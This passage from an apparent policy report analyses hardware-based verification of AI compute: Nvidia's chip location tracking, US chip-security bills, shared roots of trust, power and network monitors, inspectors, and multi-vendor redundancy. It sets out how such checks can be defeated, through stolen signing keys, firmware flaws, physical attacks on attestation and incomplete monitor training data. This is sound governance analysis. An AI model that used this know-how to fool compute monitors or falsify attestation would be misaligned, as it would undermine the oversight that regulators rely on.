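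The same article describes a disagreement about whether signals from chips would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but not in writing, that the company could do it. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account fits what Nvidia has since done, but it doesn't show that a check would withstand a determined smuggler.

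Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced accelerator. The chip could not connect without a verified licence. That would move US policy from reporting a chip's location to controlling whether it runs.

### Nvidia's own location software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that customers use to monitor the performance of their accelerators across several data centres. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses server data and signal delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, and that it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a small fraction of the accelerators Nvidia has sold.

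On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced a wider programme to enforce export controls. Neoclouds outside the United States must now use its free Fleet Intelligence tool, Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Nvidia is also creating a team for national security and global intelligence. A new head of compliance will report to Huang and the board, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*.

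These steps are the best evidence that concentration speeds up deployment. Nvidia set the requirement for a class of foreign companies without waiting for Congress. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a claim that cloud companies there must join the monitoring programme to become official partners, which gives them a commercial reason to comply.

The same steps also show the limits of a vendor's own rule. Such a rule applies to customers who want to keep buying from Nvidia, but a smuggler may buy through an intermediary and never deal with the company again. Nvidia can also relax the rule when political pressure fades. A law would be harder to reverse and could also apply to AMD and Google.

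### Nvidia's objection and the Clipper chip

Nvidia argued against compulsory controls in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025). It said that a kill switch, a built-in way to disable chips remotely, would be a permanent weakness because hackers and hostile states would try to take it over. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. Nvidia also denied that its chips contain kill switches or backdoors (hidden ways around a system's security).

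The company also listed uses of its GPUs, including medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. These uses are a good reason not to put a kill switch in every GPU, but a weak objection to a rule that covers only accelerators in large AI data centres.

Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. The National Security Agency designed it so that investigators could still listen. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy of that key. With legal permission, investigators could obtain both halves and decode the calls. During each call, the chip also sent a short block of data that identified the key investigators needed.

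In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the chip's check on this block was only 16 bits long, which allows 65,536 possible values. Users could find a false block that passed the check, then encrypt their calls so that investigators could not decrypt them. Few people bought products with the chip, partly because they did not want the government to hold their keys, and the government abandoned it within a few years.

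Nvidia cites the Clipper chip to argue that built-in access creates a central target for attackers. The stored keys were such a target, but the flaw that Blaze found instead let users escape the government's control. The case is therefore also a warning to supporters of chip rules, which could burden honest buyers while others get around the mechanism.

The comparison fits some mechanisms much better than others. A location check doesn't give anyone access to a customer's data, and if it fails, the regulator gets a false answer or no answer. A renewable licence is closer to what Nvidia fears, because whoever controls the licensing key can stop other people's machines. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that even location checks would make chips less secure. Any new code can contain flaws, but a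 check that reuses an existing key and only answers requests should add fewer flaws than a system that can halt the chip.

Nvidia's later actions weaken part of its argument. In 2025 it distinguished hardware controls from optional software that works with the user's knowledge and consent. Fleet Intelligence is still software, and the neoclouds know about it, but it is no longer optional for neoclouds outside the United States that want Nvidia's chips.

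### China's suspicions

Nvidia was also trying to reassure Chinese customers. On 31 July 2025, days before Nvidia published its statement, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, an accelerator that Nvidia had made less powerful to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely. The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor.

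China had other reasons to raise the matter, since doubts about Nvidia help Chinese chipmakers. But a buyer in any country would want to know whether a foreign government could locate or disable its computers. Foster had told Reuters a few months earlier that he wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, so the regulator was reacting to a real proposal.

In July 2026, Beijing also denounced the three bills themselves as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

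### Whether openness answers the objection

Supporters reply that Nvidia is attacking something they have not proposed. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, writes in *The Chip Security Act* that it also opposes backdoors and kill switches. The group cites prototypes of location checks on H100s and stresses that the bill does not require any particular technology. A location check differs from a secret switch if the owner knows about it and anyone can inspect its code. Such a check could even help Nvidia, because a government that can see where chips go may allow more exports.

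This is a good answer for a check that only reports a location, but the fund overstates what the bill guarantees when it claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The passage it quotes only bars reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. The passage does not prohibit a company from adding such a mechanism, and a later law such as Foster's could require one.

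Supporters of chip rules have also discussed enforcement, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location reports could offer a way to deactivate chips that end up in countries under export controls. A buyer may reasonably worry that a software update will turn a reporting feature into an enforcement feature.

Much of Nvidia's firmware and security hardware is secret, so outsiders could inspect a published location program but not all of the firmware and hardware it relies on. Even if the design were completely open, a buyer would need evidence that the factory had followed it. Petrie and colleagues accept this and propose that all parties monitor the supply chain for the guarantee processors and their enclosures.

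A fully open flexHEG could also act as an off-switch. If a chip must install a signed update every three months, whoever signs the updates can disable it by withholding one. The owner would know this in advance, which removes the secrecy Nvidia complains about but leaves the owner just as dependent. Petrie and colleagues propose dividing the power so that several states would have to agree before anyone could change the rules. That could reassure a Chinese buyer more than published code would, but Washington and Beijing would first have to agree on who holds the signing keys.

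## What happens to oversight when every check trusts the same hardware

A regulator overseeing an AI developer may want to know how much computing the developer did, where its chips are, which jobs they ran and how a model performed in a safety test. Chips could supply signed evidence on all of this. But if the chips all come from Nvidia, all of that evidence depends on Nvidia's keys and firmware, and one failure could make false evidence look valid.

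### One root of trust behind four kinds of evidence

Firmware would count a chip's operations for a compute record and log its jobs for a workload report. The chip would use its secret key to sign both, as well as the timed reply that shows where it is. In a protected evaluation, an auditor tests a model in the chip's confidential-computing mode, which keeps the weights hidden from the auditor and the questions hidden from the developer. Baker and colleagues mention a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute ran evaluations of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-software organisation.

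| Evidence | What a true report shows | What a false report could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Compute record | How many operations the chips performed | A training run above a legal threshold |
| Location report | That a chip is near a known server | A smuggled chip |
| Workload report | Which jobs the chips ran | Training on chips declared for serving customers |
| Protected evaluation | How the declared model scored | A safer model substituted for the real one |

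How much evidence is in doubt depends on what has failed. An attacker who extracts one chip's secret key can impersonate that chip. A serious firmware flaw casts doubt on every chip that runs the firmware, and a stolen Nvidia signing key casts doubt on every chip that accepts Nvidia's signature. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists three chip generations that support its confidential computing: Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. A weakness in one generation could also exist in the next if engineers reused the same code or circuit.

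Asking another company to check the evidence may add less independence than it appears to. For example, Intel's attestation service can issue a signed verdict on an Nvidia accelerator, but it gets that verdict by sending the evidence to Nvidia's service and copying the answer into the document Intel signs.

The evidence can also depend on a second vendor's hardware. Nvidia's confidential computing relies on the server's main processor, usually from Intel or AMD, to protect a virtual machine. If the processor and the accelerator each had an independent 5 per cent chance of a serious security failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8 per cent.

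### Three checks that can fail together

Suppose an overseer uses three independent checks, and each misses a violation 10 per cent of the time. All three miss it 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or 0.1 per cent. Now suppose the checks share a root of trust, there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody has broken it, and a broken root defeats all three checks. The chance of missing the violation becomes 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001), or about 5.1 per cent, which is about 51 times as high.

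Adding more checks that trust the same hardware hardly helps, as the next table shows. All the figures in the table are invented, because nobody has measured the chance that an attacker has broken Nvidia's root of trust.

| Arrangement | Chance of missing a violation |
|---|---|
| Three independent checks | 0.1% |
| Three checks with a shared root | 5.1% |
| Five checks with a shared root | 5.0% |
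| Three checks with a shared root, each missing only 1% | 5.0% |
| Three checks with a shared root, plus an outside check that misses 30% | 1.5% |

A mediocre outside check does far more good than two extra chip-based checks, because it still works when the root of trust does not.

Clean results are also less reassuring when the checks share a root. Suppose the overseer initially puts the chance of a violation at 10 per cent, and honest developers never set off an alarm. After three clean results, the chance is about 1 in 9,000 if the checks are independent, but about 1 in 180 if they share the root.

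Even this may be too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that violations are equally likely whether or not the root is broken. A government may wait to cheat until it has secretly found a way to falsify chip reports. There would then be fewer violations, but the chips would detect almost none of them.

### Visible and silent failures

If a chip stops sending reports, the overseer knows that something is wrong and can send an inspector, but false reports with valid signatures give the overseer no reason to look further. If somebody later discovers that a signing key leaked two years ago, every report since the leak is in doubt.

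An experiment on power monitoring shows both obvious and hidden failures. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a monitor on recordings of the electric current an Nvidia H200 drew during permitted work, so that it would raise an alarm at anything else. When the recordings left out idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip sat idle, which made it obviously useless. A different gap in the recordings made the alarm threshold too high, so the monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarm during permitted work.

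An overseer can look for silent failures by showing a monitor examples of AI training that it should flag. Kimpson's working monitor flagged all of these examples, while the failed one flagged only 0.17 per cent. But the test did not expose a different kind of corruption in the recordings, which left the monitor flagging more than 99 per cent of ordinary training but none of a disguised form. Chip-based checks need similar tests, such as sending a few chips to places where they should fail a location check.

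Such tests could be as valuable as better hardware. In the three-check example, suppose the overseer notices four out of five breaks in the root of trust and then finds the violation by other means. The chance of missing a violation falls from 5.1 to about 1.1 per cent, the same as if breaks were a fifth as common.

Governments have costly options when they know that monitoring has failed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require operators to switch off AI hardware that inspectors could not adequately check, and inspectors to confirm that it stayed off. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the same last resort and notes that it would end the economic benefits of running existing models. It adds that strong suspicion that chips had been subverted could undermine an agreement even if nobody had subverted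 them.

### Why confidence in chip security is low

Baker and colleagues, who drew on 18 expert interviews to study six layers of verification, are most doubtful about the layer inside the chip. Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated the security features of leading companies. Intel counted 55 flaws found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. Hardware-security academics told the team that chip companies rarely invite leading research laboratories to attack their products. When the study appeared in July 2025, Nvidia had no programme to reward outsiders for reporting flaws.

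Experts also recommended a separate part of the chip used only for security, because a small, simple component is easier to protect. Nvidia's GPU System Processor is used for more than security. Commercial pressure works against such changes because customers pay for speed and early delivery, and stronger security can make chips slower and delay their release.

A flaw in a chip's circuits cannot be patched, so removing it would mean replacing the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. An overseer who discovered such a flaw would probably have to keep relying on the flawed chips for years.

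Some hardware security has improved. Breaking the startup protection on iPhones was common in the early 2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones that have not been updated for several years. Baker and colleagues accept that existing AI chips may be secure enough. Without a major effort, though, they expect chip-based checks to have irreparable flaws that a determined state could exploit.

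Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that the main danger for location checks is that someone could copy a chip's secret key. Outsiders do not know how well Nvidia has protected the H100's key. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably not secure against the most capable states, because the chips don't seem to have been tested extremely rigorously. They estimate that new chips with better protection would take at least two years.

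In 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that undermined attestation in some confidential-computing systems from Intel and AMD. According to SecurityWeek, it also undermined attestation in Nvidia accelerators that rely on those systems. The attack required physical access. AMD says it plans no fix because its product was not meant to resist physical attacks (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025), and Intel also says such attacks are out of scope (*TEE.fail*, 2025). The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

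The vendors' position makes sense for a bank that rents servers from a reputable cloud company, because guards and locked doors keep strangers away from the machines. But it is a serious problem for an arms inspector, because the party being inspected owns the building. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum blockchain researchers, points out that attestation can show what software a machine is running, but not who has custody of the machine or whether they have tampered with it. An overseer has to establish custody and check for tampering in some other way.

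### Checks that do not depend on the chip

Evidence about a data centre also comes from its power supply, network cables, buildings and staff. None of these sources is enough alone, but a flaw in Nvidia's firmware would not automatically disable them.

| Check | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Power sensors | Undeclared training, or a limit on total computing | Which model the chips trained; hidden work that fits within the limit |
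| Network recorders | Whether data leaving the site matches the declared jobs | Work whose results stay inside; other sites |
| Satellites | Large data centres | Small or disguised sites; what any site computes |
| Inspectors | How many chips are present, and which ones | What the chips do between visits; undeclared sites |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Plans, hidden sites and tampering | Projects with a small, loyal staff |

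Kimpson's power monitor worked very well when its recordings were complete. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second samples that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. It also detected all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. However, the experiment used a single H200 and a small model with 168 million parameters, and the simulated cheater did not adapt to the monitor, so large clusters and determined states will be harder to monitor.

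Measuring the amount of computing is harder than recognising training. Different calculations use different amounts of energy, so the same meter reading could come from many workloads. If a declared job could use anything from 70 to 100 kilowatt-hours and the meter reads 100, up to 30 kilowatt-hours might have gone to something else.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computing on Nvidia's A100 a power meter could fail to rule out. Their upper limit was 116 per cent of the machine's capacity for the declared type of calculation, which can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster type. That limit was theoretical and cautious, but a schedule based on their measurements hid at least 41 per cent. When the overseer could also rerun the declared work and observe the chip's operating conditions, the limit fell to 5.9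 per cent under the strictest rules.

If those percentages held for a site with 100,000 H100s, hidden work could reach 10²⁶ operations in about four weeks at 41 per cent, or in more than six months at 5.9 per cent. The slower rate would give the overseer much longer to notice, but a patient cheater could still finish.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording all network traffic entering or leaving a data centre. A device on the external connections would turn each piece of data into a short fingerprint and send only the fingerprints to inspectors, while the operator kept the original data. Inspectors could later pick fingerprints at random and require the operator to produce the matching data in a secure facility. If the operator had misreported 0.1 per cent of the records, 3,200 of these random checks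 would have about a 96 per cent chance of exposing it.

Neither side would have to trust a processor that the other had supplied. Simple optical splitters would let the operator see exactly what the inspectors received and confirm that no secrets had leaked. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. They have published a design but have not reported a working device.

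The proposal aims to stop the results of secret work from leaving the data centre unnoticed, so inspectors would also have to make sure that nobody carried out a disk or installed another connection. It does not directly stop the work itself. Checking that outgoing data came from the declared job means rerunning that job, which is still difficult because AI calculations do not always give exactly the same output.

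Recorders between individual accelerators would reveal more, but Baker and colleagues warn that engineers would have to redesign some of the hardware around the chips. The recorders would also be useless if the chips encrypted their traffic and the overseer lacked the key. The encrypted links that O'Gara and colleagues recommend for chip-based checks could therefore make this independent check harder, unless the rules also required operators to share the keys.

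*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, that many chips would need about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Satellites are therefore useful against a rushed secret project, but less so against a slow one or one spread over several small sites.

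Public records can fill some of the gap. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips (in H100 equivalents) to the companies that owned them. It had traced only 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings, although it was looking only for very large sites. Hidden chips will become harder to find if dangerous models need less computing power, because a smaller building will then hold enough chips to train one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) stresses that monitoring declared chips, however well it works, cannot rule out training in a secret data centre.

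Scher and Thiergart emphasise that people can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist. Inspectors can count chips, check their serial numbers and install cameras, much like inspections under nuclear agreements. If an operator had secretly removed 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips, checking 300 of the listed chips at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one missing. However, governments would have to let foreigners into some of their most sensitive buildings.

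Seven of the eight proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors. Four include checks inside the chip, and four include external devices such as power sensors. The draft treaty on superintelligence includes all three.

A large secret project needs many people to keep quiet. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 94 per cent. With 20 people, it would be about 18 per cent. The real chances are probably lower, because a violator would choose loyal staff and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues also expect reporting by staff to become a weaker check as AI takes over more of the work.

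Governments can encourage people to report chip smuggling. NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026) reports that the US Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in May 2026. A tip from a warehouse worker does not depend on Nvidia's firmware, so it would still be useful if smugglers had defeated the location check.

### Whether imperfect chip checks are worth having

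Supporters of chip-based checks can reply that without them there would often be very little enforcement. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the US office responsible for export controls has so few resources that stopping smuggling has been almost impossible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate that the software and a few dozen reference servers needed for location checks would cost less than $1 million over several years. Scher and Thiergart agree that weak checks can be useful, especially in combination.

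The reply is persuasive for ordinary smuggling. If faking a smuggled chip's location cost $20,000 and the smuggler expected a $10,000 profit on the chip, the check would make the trade unprofitable even though a skilled attacker could defeat it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy doubts that location checks would work reliably at scale, but a check used only to decide where inspectors look first can be useful despite many errors.

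If falsifying one chip's location costs $20,000, doing so for 30,000 chips would cost $600 million. States can afford much more than that, and Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars to get around an agreement. If a $50 million research project found a firmware flaw that worked on all 30,000 chips, the cost would fall to about $1,700 per chip. A common design therefore weakens the argument that imperfect checks make cheating expensive, because the cheater may have to pay only once to find a flaw that works on every chip.

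Governments may also be tempted to save money by replacing inspectors with chip reports. Suppose inspectors alone miss 20 per cent of violations. The three chip-based checks with a shared root do better on average, missing 5.1 per cent, and using them alongside inspectors would reduce the figure to about 1 per cent. But without inspectors, no check would remain that could catch a cheater who had broken the root of trust.

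The draft Chip Security Act treats inspections, company statements and chip signals as alternatives, but using inspections and chip signals together would protect against more kinds of failure. Company statements add less, since a company may rely on the same chip signals when it writes them.

### Rival states and one country's vendor

Chip-based checks work best when the overseer trusts the vendor more than the operator. The US government is roughly in this position when it checks whether an Asian cloud company has diverted Nvidia's chips. China would have less reason to accept Nvidia's evidence, particularly about American data centres. The US government could order an American company to sign firmware that hid an American violation, or that made a Chinese operator appear to have broken the rules.

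Neither has happened as far as anyone knows, but suspicion is enough to block an agreement. China Daily (2025) reported that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 and asked it to submit proof. No document could have shown that every chip matched its design. Washington would have the same doubts about evidence signed by Huawei.

Baker and colleagues suggest that a vendor could transfer the power to approve a chip's firmware to an agreed verifier. This would remove the vendor's continuing control, but it would not reveal a hidden function already in the circuits. States could also take apart a sample of chips to look for one, but Nvidia would first have to disclose its secret designs.

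Separate monitoring devices are a more promising basis for trust between rivals. A current sensor or an optical splitter is much simpler than an accelerator, so both sides can inspect it thoroughly or build it together. An overseer can also rerun part of a declared job on its own country's chips, although the operator would have to adapt the code. Each government could still use its intelligence services to look for the other's undeclared sites.

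## Whether using several vendors reduces the risk

A second vendor protects a developer only if the two vendors' products fail for different reasons. The ten-developer calculation used an invented figure for this overlap, with the products sharing a tenth of their risk. Researchers have measured the overlap for some kinds of software, but not for accelerators. They found that separate products share more mistakes than chance would predict, but that using more than one can still help a great deal.

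### Separately written programs that fail together

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification. A computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. This works best if the versions fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether they do. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version first had to pass 200 trial cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

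Six versions never failed, and 23 gave correct results more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more versions failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. In two cases, eight versions failed together.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. The students had not copied each other, and the researchers did not blame the specification. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people make the same mistakes there.

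The published counts also show how much the extra versions helped. An average version failed on about 700 cases in a million. Two versions picked at random failed together on about 13, fewer than 700 but far more than the 0.4 expected if their failures were independent. A majority vote among three random versions would have failed on about 37.

The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not hold for other programs. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and the two researchers wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described their work inaccurately.

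Later work supports caution about assuming that failures are independent. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that hardware parts can wear out independently, but that design faults in software are not necessarily independent. Butler and Finelli of NASA argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence where failures must be extremely rare. The same difficulty applies to chip vendors. If two vendors each had an independent 2 per cent chance of failing in a year, both would fail in the same year about once in 2,500 years, which is too rare for anyone to confirm by observation.

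According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have revived interest in writing several independent versions of the same program because they make extra versions cheap. They could also make it cheaper to use a second chip platform by adapting a developer's code to it. But if rival vendors use the same model to write their drivers, the drivers may contain the same mistakes.

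### Flaws that operating systems share

Operating systems are a closer comparison with chip vendors, because companies and volunteers developed them over many years for real customers. *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2013) examined 2,270 security flaws that a US government database had recorded in 11 operating systems between 1994 and 2011, and counted how many affected both systems in each pair. The last column below shows that number divided by the total for whichever system in the pair had fewer flaws.

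| Pair | Relationship | Shared flaws | Share of flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2003 and Windows 2008 | Successive versions | 282 | 84% |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | Common ancestor | 57 | 37% |
| Debian and Red Hat | Both Linux | 66 | 31% |
| NetBSD and Solaris | Different families | 18 | 13% |
| Debian and Windows 2000 | Different families | 1 | 0.5% |
| NetBSD and Ubuntu | Different families | 0 | 0% |

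No pair from different families shared more than 13 per cent, so an overlap of 10 per cent is a fairly cautious assumption for unrelated products, but it is far too low for related ones. A developer that owns both Hopper and Blackwell accelerators has two generations from one vendor, which is more like owning two versions of Windows.

The most widespread flaws were in shared components. One flaw, in internet connection code that developers often reuse, affected six of the 11 systems. Another affected five systems because they used the same program to look up internet addresses. Shared server management firmware could likewise expose accelerators from different vendors to the same flaw.

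Operators can reduce the number of flaws their systems share by removing software they don't need. When Garcia and colleagues left out optional applications and counted only flaws that an attacker could use over a network, the number of shared flaws fell by about three quarters.

The database has weaknesses that could bias the results in either direction. Some entries may list a system that nobody checked for the flaw, and others may omit a system that had it. Researchers also examine popular products more closely, so a little-used system may seem to share fewer flaws than it does. Even when systems share a flaw, attackers may need a separate method for each one.

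Garcia and colleagues describe two other studies with different results. One compared four database products and found only a few bugs that affected more than one product, and none that made more than two fail together. The other reviewed 2,356 security notices from 2000 to 2010 and found that 21 per cent concerned more than one vendor. It covered all kinds of software, including applications that many vendors include in their own products.

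### Varying the copies of one product

A single vendor can also vary the copies of its software. In automated diversity, a compiler (the program that turns source code into machine code) produces many versions that do the same job but have different internal layouts. An attack that relies on a piece of code being at an exact location may then work on one customer's copy but fail on another's.

In *Diversity as an Enabler for Cyber Resilience*, Coffman and Gearhart (2019) tested six such techniques against 123 working attacks, using 100 varied copies of each target program. Used together, the six techniques stopped about 73 per cent of attacks that took control of a program, but only 13 per cent of attacks that read its memory. They also made programs take almost nine times as long to run. Four of the techniques added little delay but stopped few attacks. The researchers think the techniques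 would work better against real attacks, which have more steps that can go wrong than the simple ones they tested.

The weak result against memory-reading attacks is the most worrying for an AI developer, because a thief who wants model weights only needs to read them. Automated diversity also can't change a chip's circuits or memory cells. If somebody inserts malicious code before the compiler runs, every varied copy will contain it.

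Varying the firmware also complicates attestation, because each variant would have a different fingerprint. With 1,000 variants of every release, Nvidia would have to publish a list of approved fingerprints 1,000 times as long or find another way to mark genuine copies. Coffman and Gearhart describe the same problem for security tools that recognise approved programs. Automated diversity is therefore better suited to drivers and management software than to firmware that outsiders need to verify.

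N-variant systems run differing copies of a program side by side. *N-Variant Systems*, by Cox, Evans and colleagues, describes a design in which two copies of a web server receive the same input, but a memory address that is valid in one is always invalid in the other. An attack that relies on a fixed address therefore makes at least one copy crash. A monitor compares the copies' requests to the operating system and stops both when they differ. Knowing how the copies were made doesn't help the attacker, because the same input still has to work on both.

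The protection covers only the types of attack for which engineers have designed a difference between the copies. The computer also has to do the work twice, and under heavy load the web server handled 48 per cent less data. Two copies of the $43.2 million training run described earlier would cost $86.4 million. Small differences in timing or arithmetic could also set off false alarms. The method would make more sense for a small program that protects something valuable, such as the one that checks attestation reports before releasing the key to a model.

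### Identical machines that warn each other

Uniformity can also help defenders. *Application Communities*, by Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis, proposes that thousands of computers running the same program share the work of monitoring it. Close monitoring slows a program down, so each computer monitors only a small part. When one detects an attack or a fault, it alerts the others, and they all start guarding that part of the program.

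In tests with a web server, a community of 15 computers could together monitor the whole program, but each computer lost 73 per cent of its speed. The loss fell to 8 per cent with 1,135 computers and 6 per cent with nearly 16,000. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators has about 1,250 servers, so a large AI developer might be able to form such a community by itself. This shared monitoring would work best for ordinary software on the servers, because few outsiders can monitor what Nvidia's firmware does inside the chip.

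With this method, a few members will fail before the others learn how to protect themselves. That may be tolerable if an attack crashes a few servers, but not if the first victim loses its model weights. The method also gives little protection if an attacker hits every site in the same minute.

A community that spans companies would work only if developers shared information quickly. NHN Cloud, for example, has still not named the driver flaws behind its breach. Members would also need to guard against false warnings, which an intruder could send to make everyone shut down.

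### Outages and stolen weights

Suppose a developer runs the same model on Nvidia chips, TPUs and Trainium chips, and each platform has an independent 2 per cent chance per year of leaking the weights. The weights stay secret only if none of the three platforms leaks them, so the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9 per cent per year, almost three times the risk with one platform.

The developer loses its whole service only if all three platforms have an outage at the same time. If each platform independently has a 2 per cent chance of an outage in a year, the chance of this would be 0.02³, or 0.0008 per cent, even if every outage lasted all year. The chance of at least one outage rises to 5.9 per cent, but the other platforms can keep running. *Thoughts on Diversity and False Diversity* (Rich, 2010) describes the same trade-off, in which a mixed system is less likely to suffer one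 catastrophic failure but has more places to attack.

If the vendors' platforms share components, using several vendors gives much less protection against a total outage, while most of the added risk of a leak remains. If a tenth of each platform's risk comes from something all three use, the chance of a total outage rises from 0.0008 per cent to about 0.2 per cent, which is about 250 times as high. The chance of a leak falls only slightly, from 5.9 to about 5.5 per cent.

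A developer can limit the added risk of theft by keeping its most valuable model on one platform and running smaller models on the others. If it needs that model on all three, it would have to cut the risk of a leak on each platform to about 0.67 per cent to bring the total risk back to the 2 per cent of a single platform.

### Checking one platform against another

Using chips from several vendors could also help protect the integrity of calculations. A developer could run the same calculation on two vendors' chips and compare the results to detect a problem with at least one of them. However, small differences don't necessarily indicate a problem, because results also vary slightly between chips that are working correctly.

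Different chips can give different results for the same calculation because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding 0.4 again still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Accelerators add millions of numbers in whatever order is fastest, and that order depends on the chip. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives an example in which Nvidia's L40S produces 0 and its A100 produces 0.0020 for the same operation.

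Such differences can change what a model writes. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites tests that varied the type and number of GPUs and how many requests they handled together. On almost every problem, reasoning models' answers diverged within about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). The same noise is one reason why repeating a training run cannot expose tampering.

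Engineers can remove much of this noise, but they usually do it by making the hardware or software more uniform. *EigenAI* (2026) requires all participants to use the same chip architecture to get exactly repeatable answers. A developer that wanted a strict check would therefore have to give up some of the variety that makes the check independent.

Cooper and colleagues found a partial way around this by fixing the order of addition and using only operations whose rounding an international standard defines. The main calculations then matched bit for bit on three generations of Nvidia chips. The same approach might work on another vendor's chips if they follow the standard, but the team tested only Nvidia's. They also describe *Hawkeye*'s method, which imitates an Nvidia chip's rounding on an ordinary processor and is about ten times slower. That would be too slow to check everything, but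 it could let an inspector check a sample exactly without an Nvidia accelerator.

An approximate check is more practical for a model's answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the company running the model and the checker use the same random seed, a number that determines the model's random choices of words. The checker feeds the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model and compares each token with the one that copy would have chosen. Where they differ, the method measures how much the copy preferred its own choice. When the model was run honestly, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched, and most mismatches were between tokens the copy rated almost equally.

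After reading only 300 tokens, the method could detect almost perfectly when a company had stored the weights less precisely to save money. It still detected large changes when the honest machines included both Nvidia's A100 and its H200. But for one of the two models, a small change in how random its word choices were became harder to distinguish from ordinary differences between the chips. Chips from two vendors may differ more than these two Nvidia chips did, which would make a careful attacker harder to detect.

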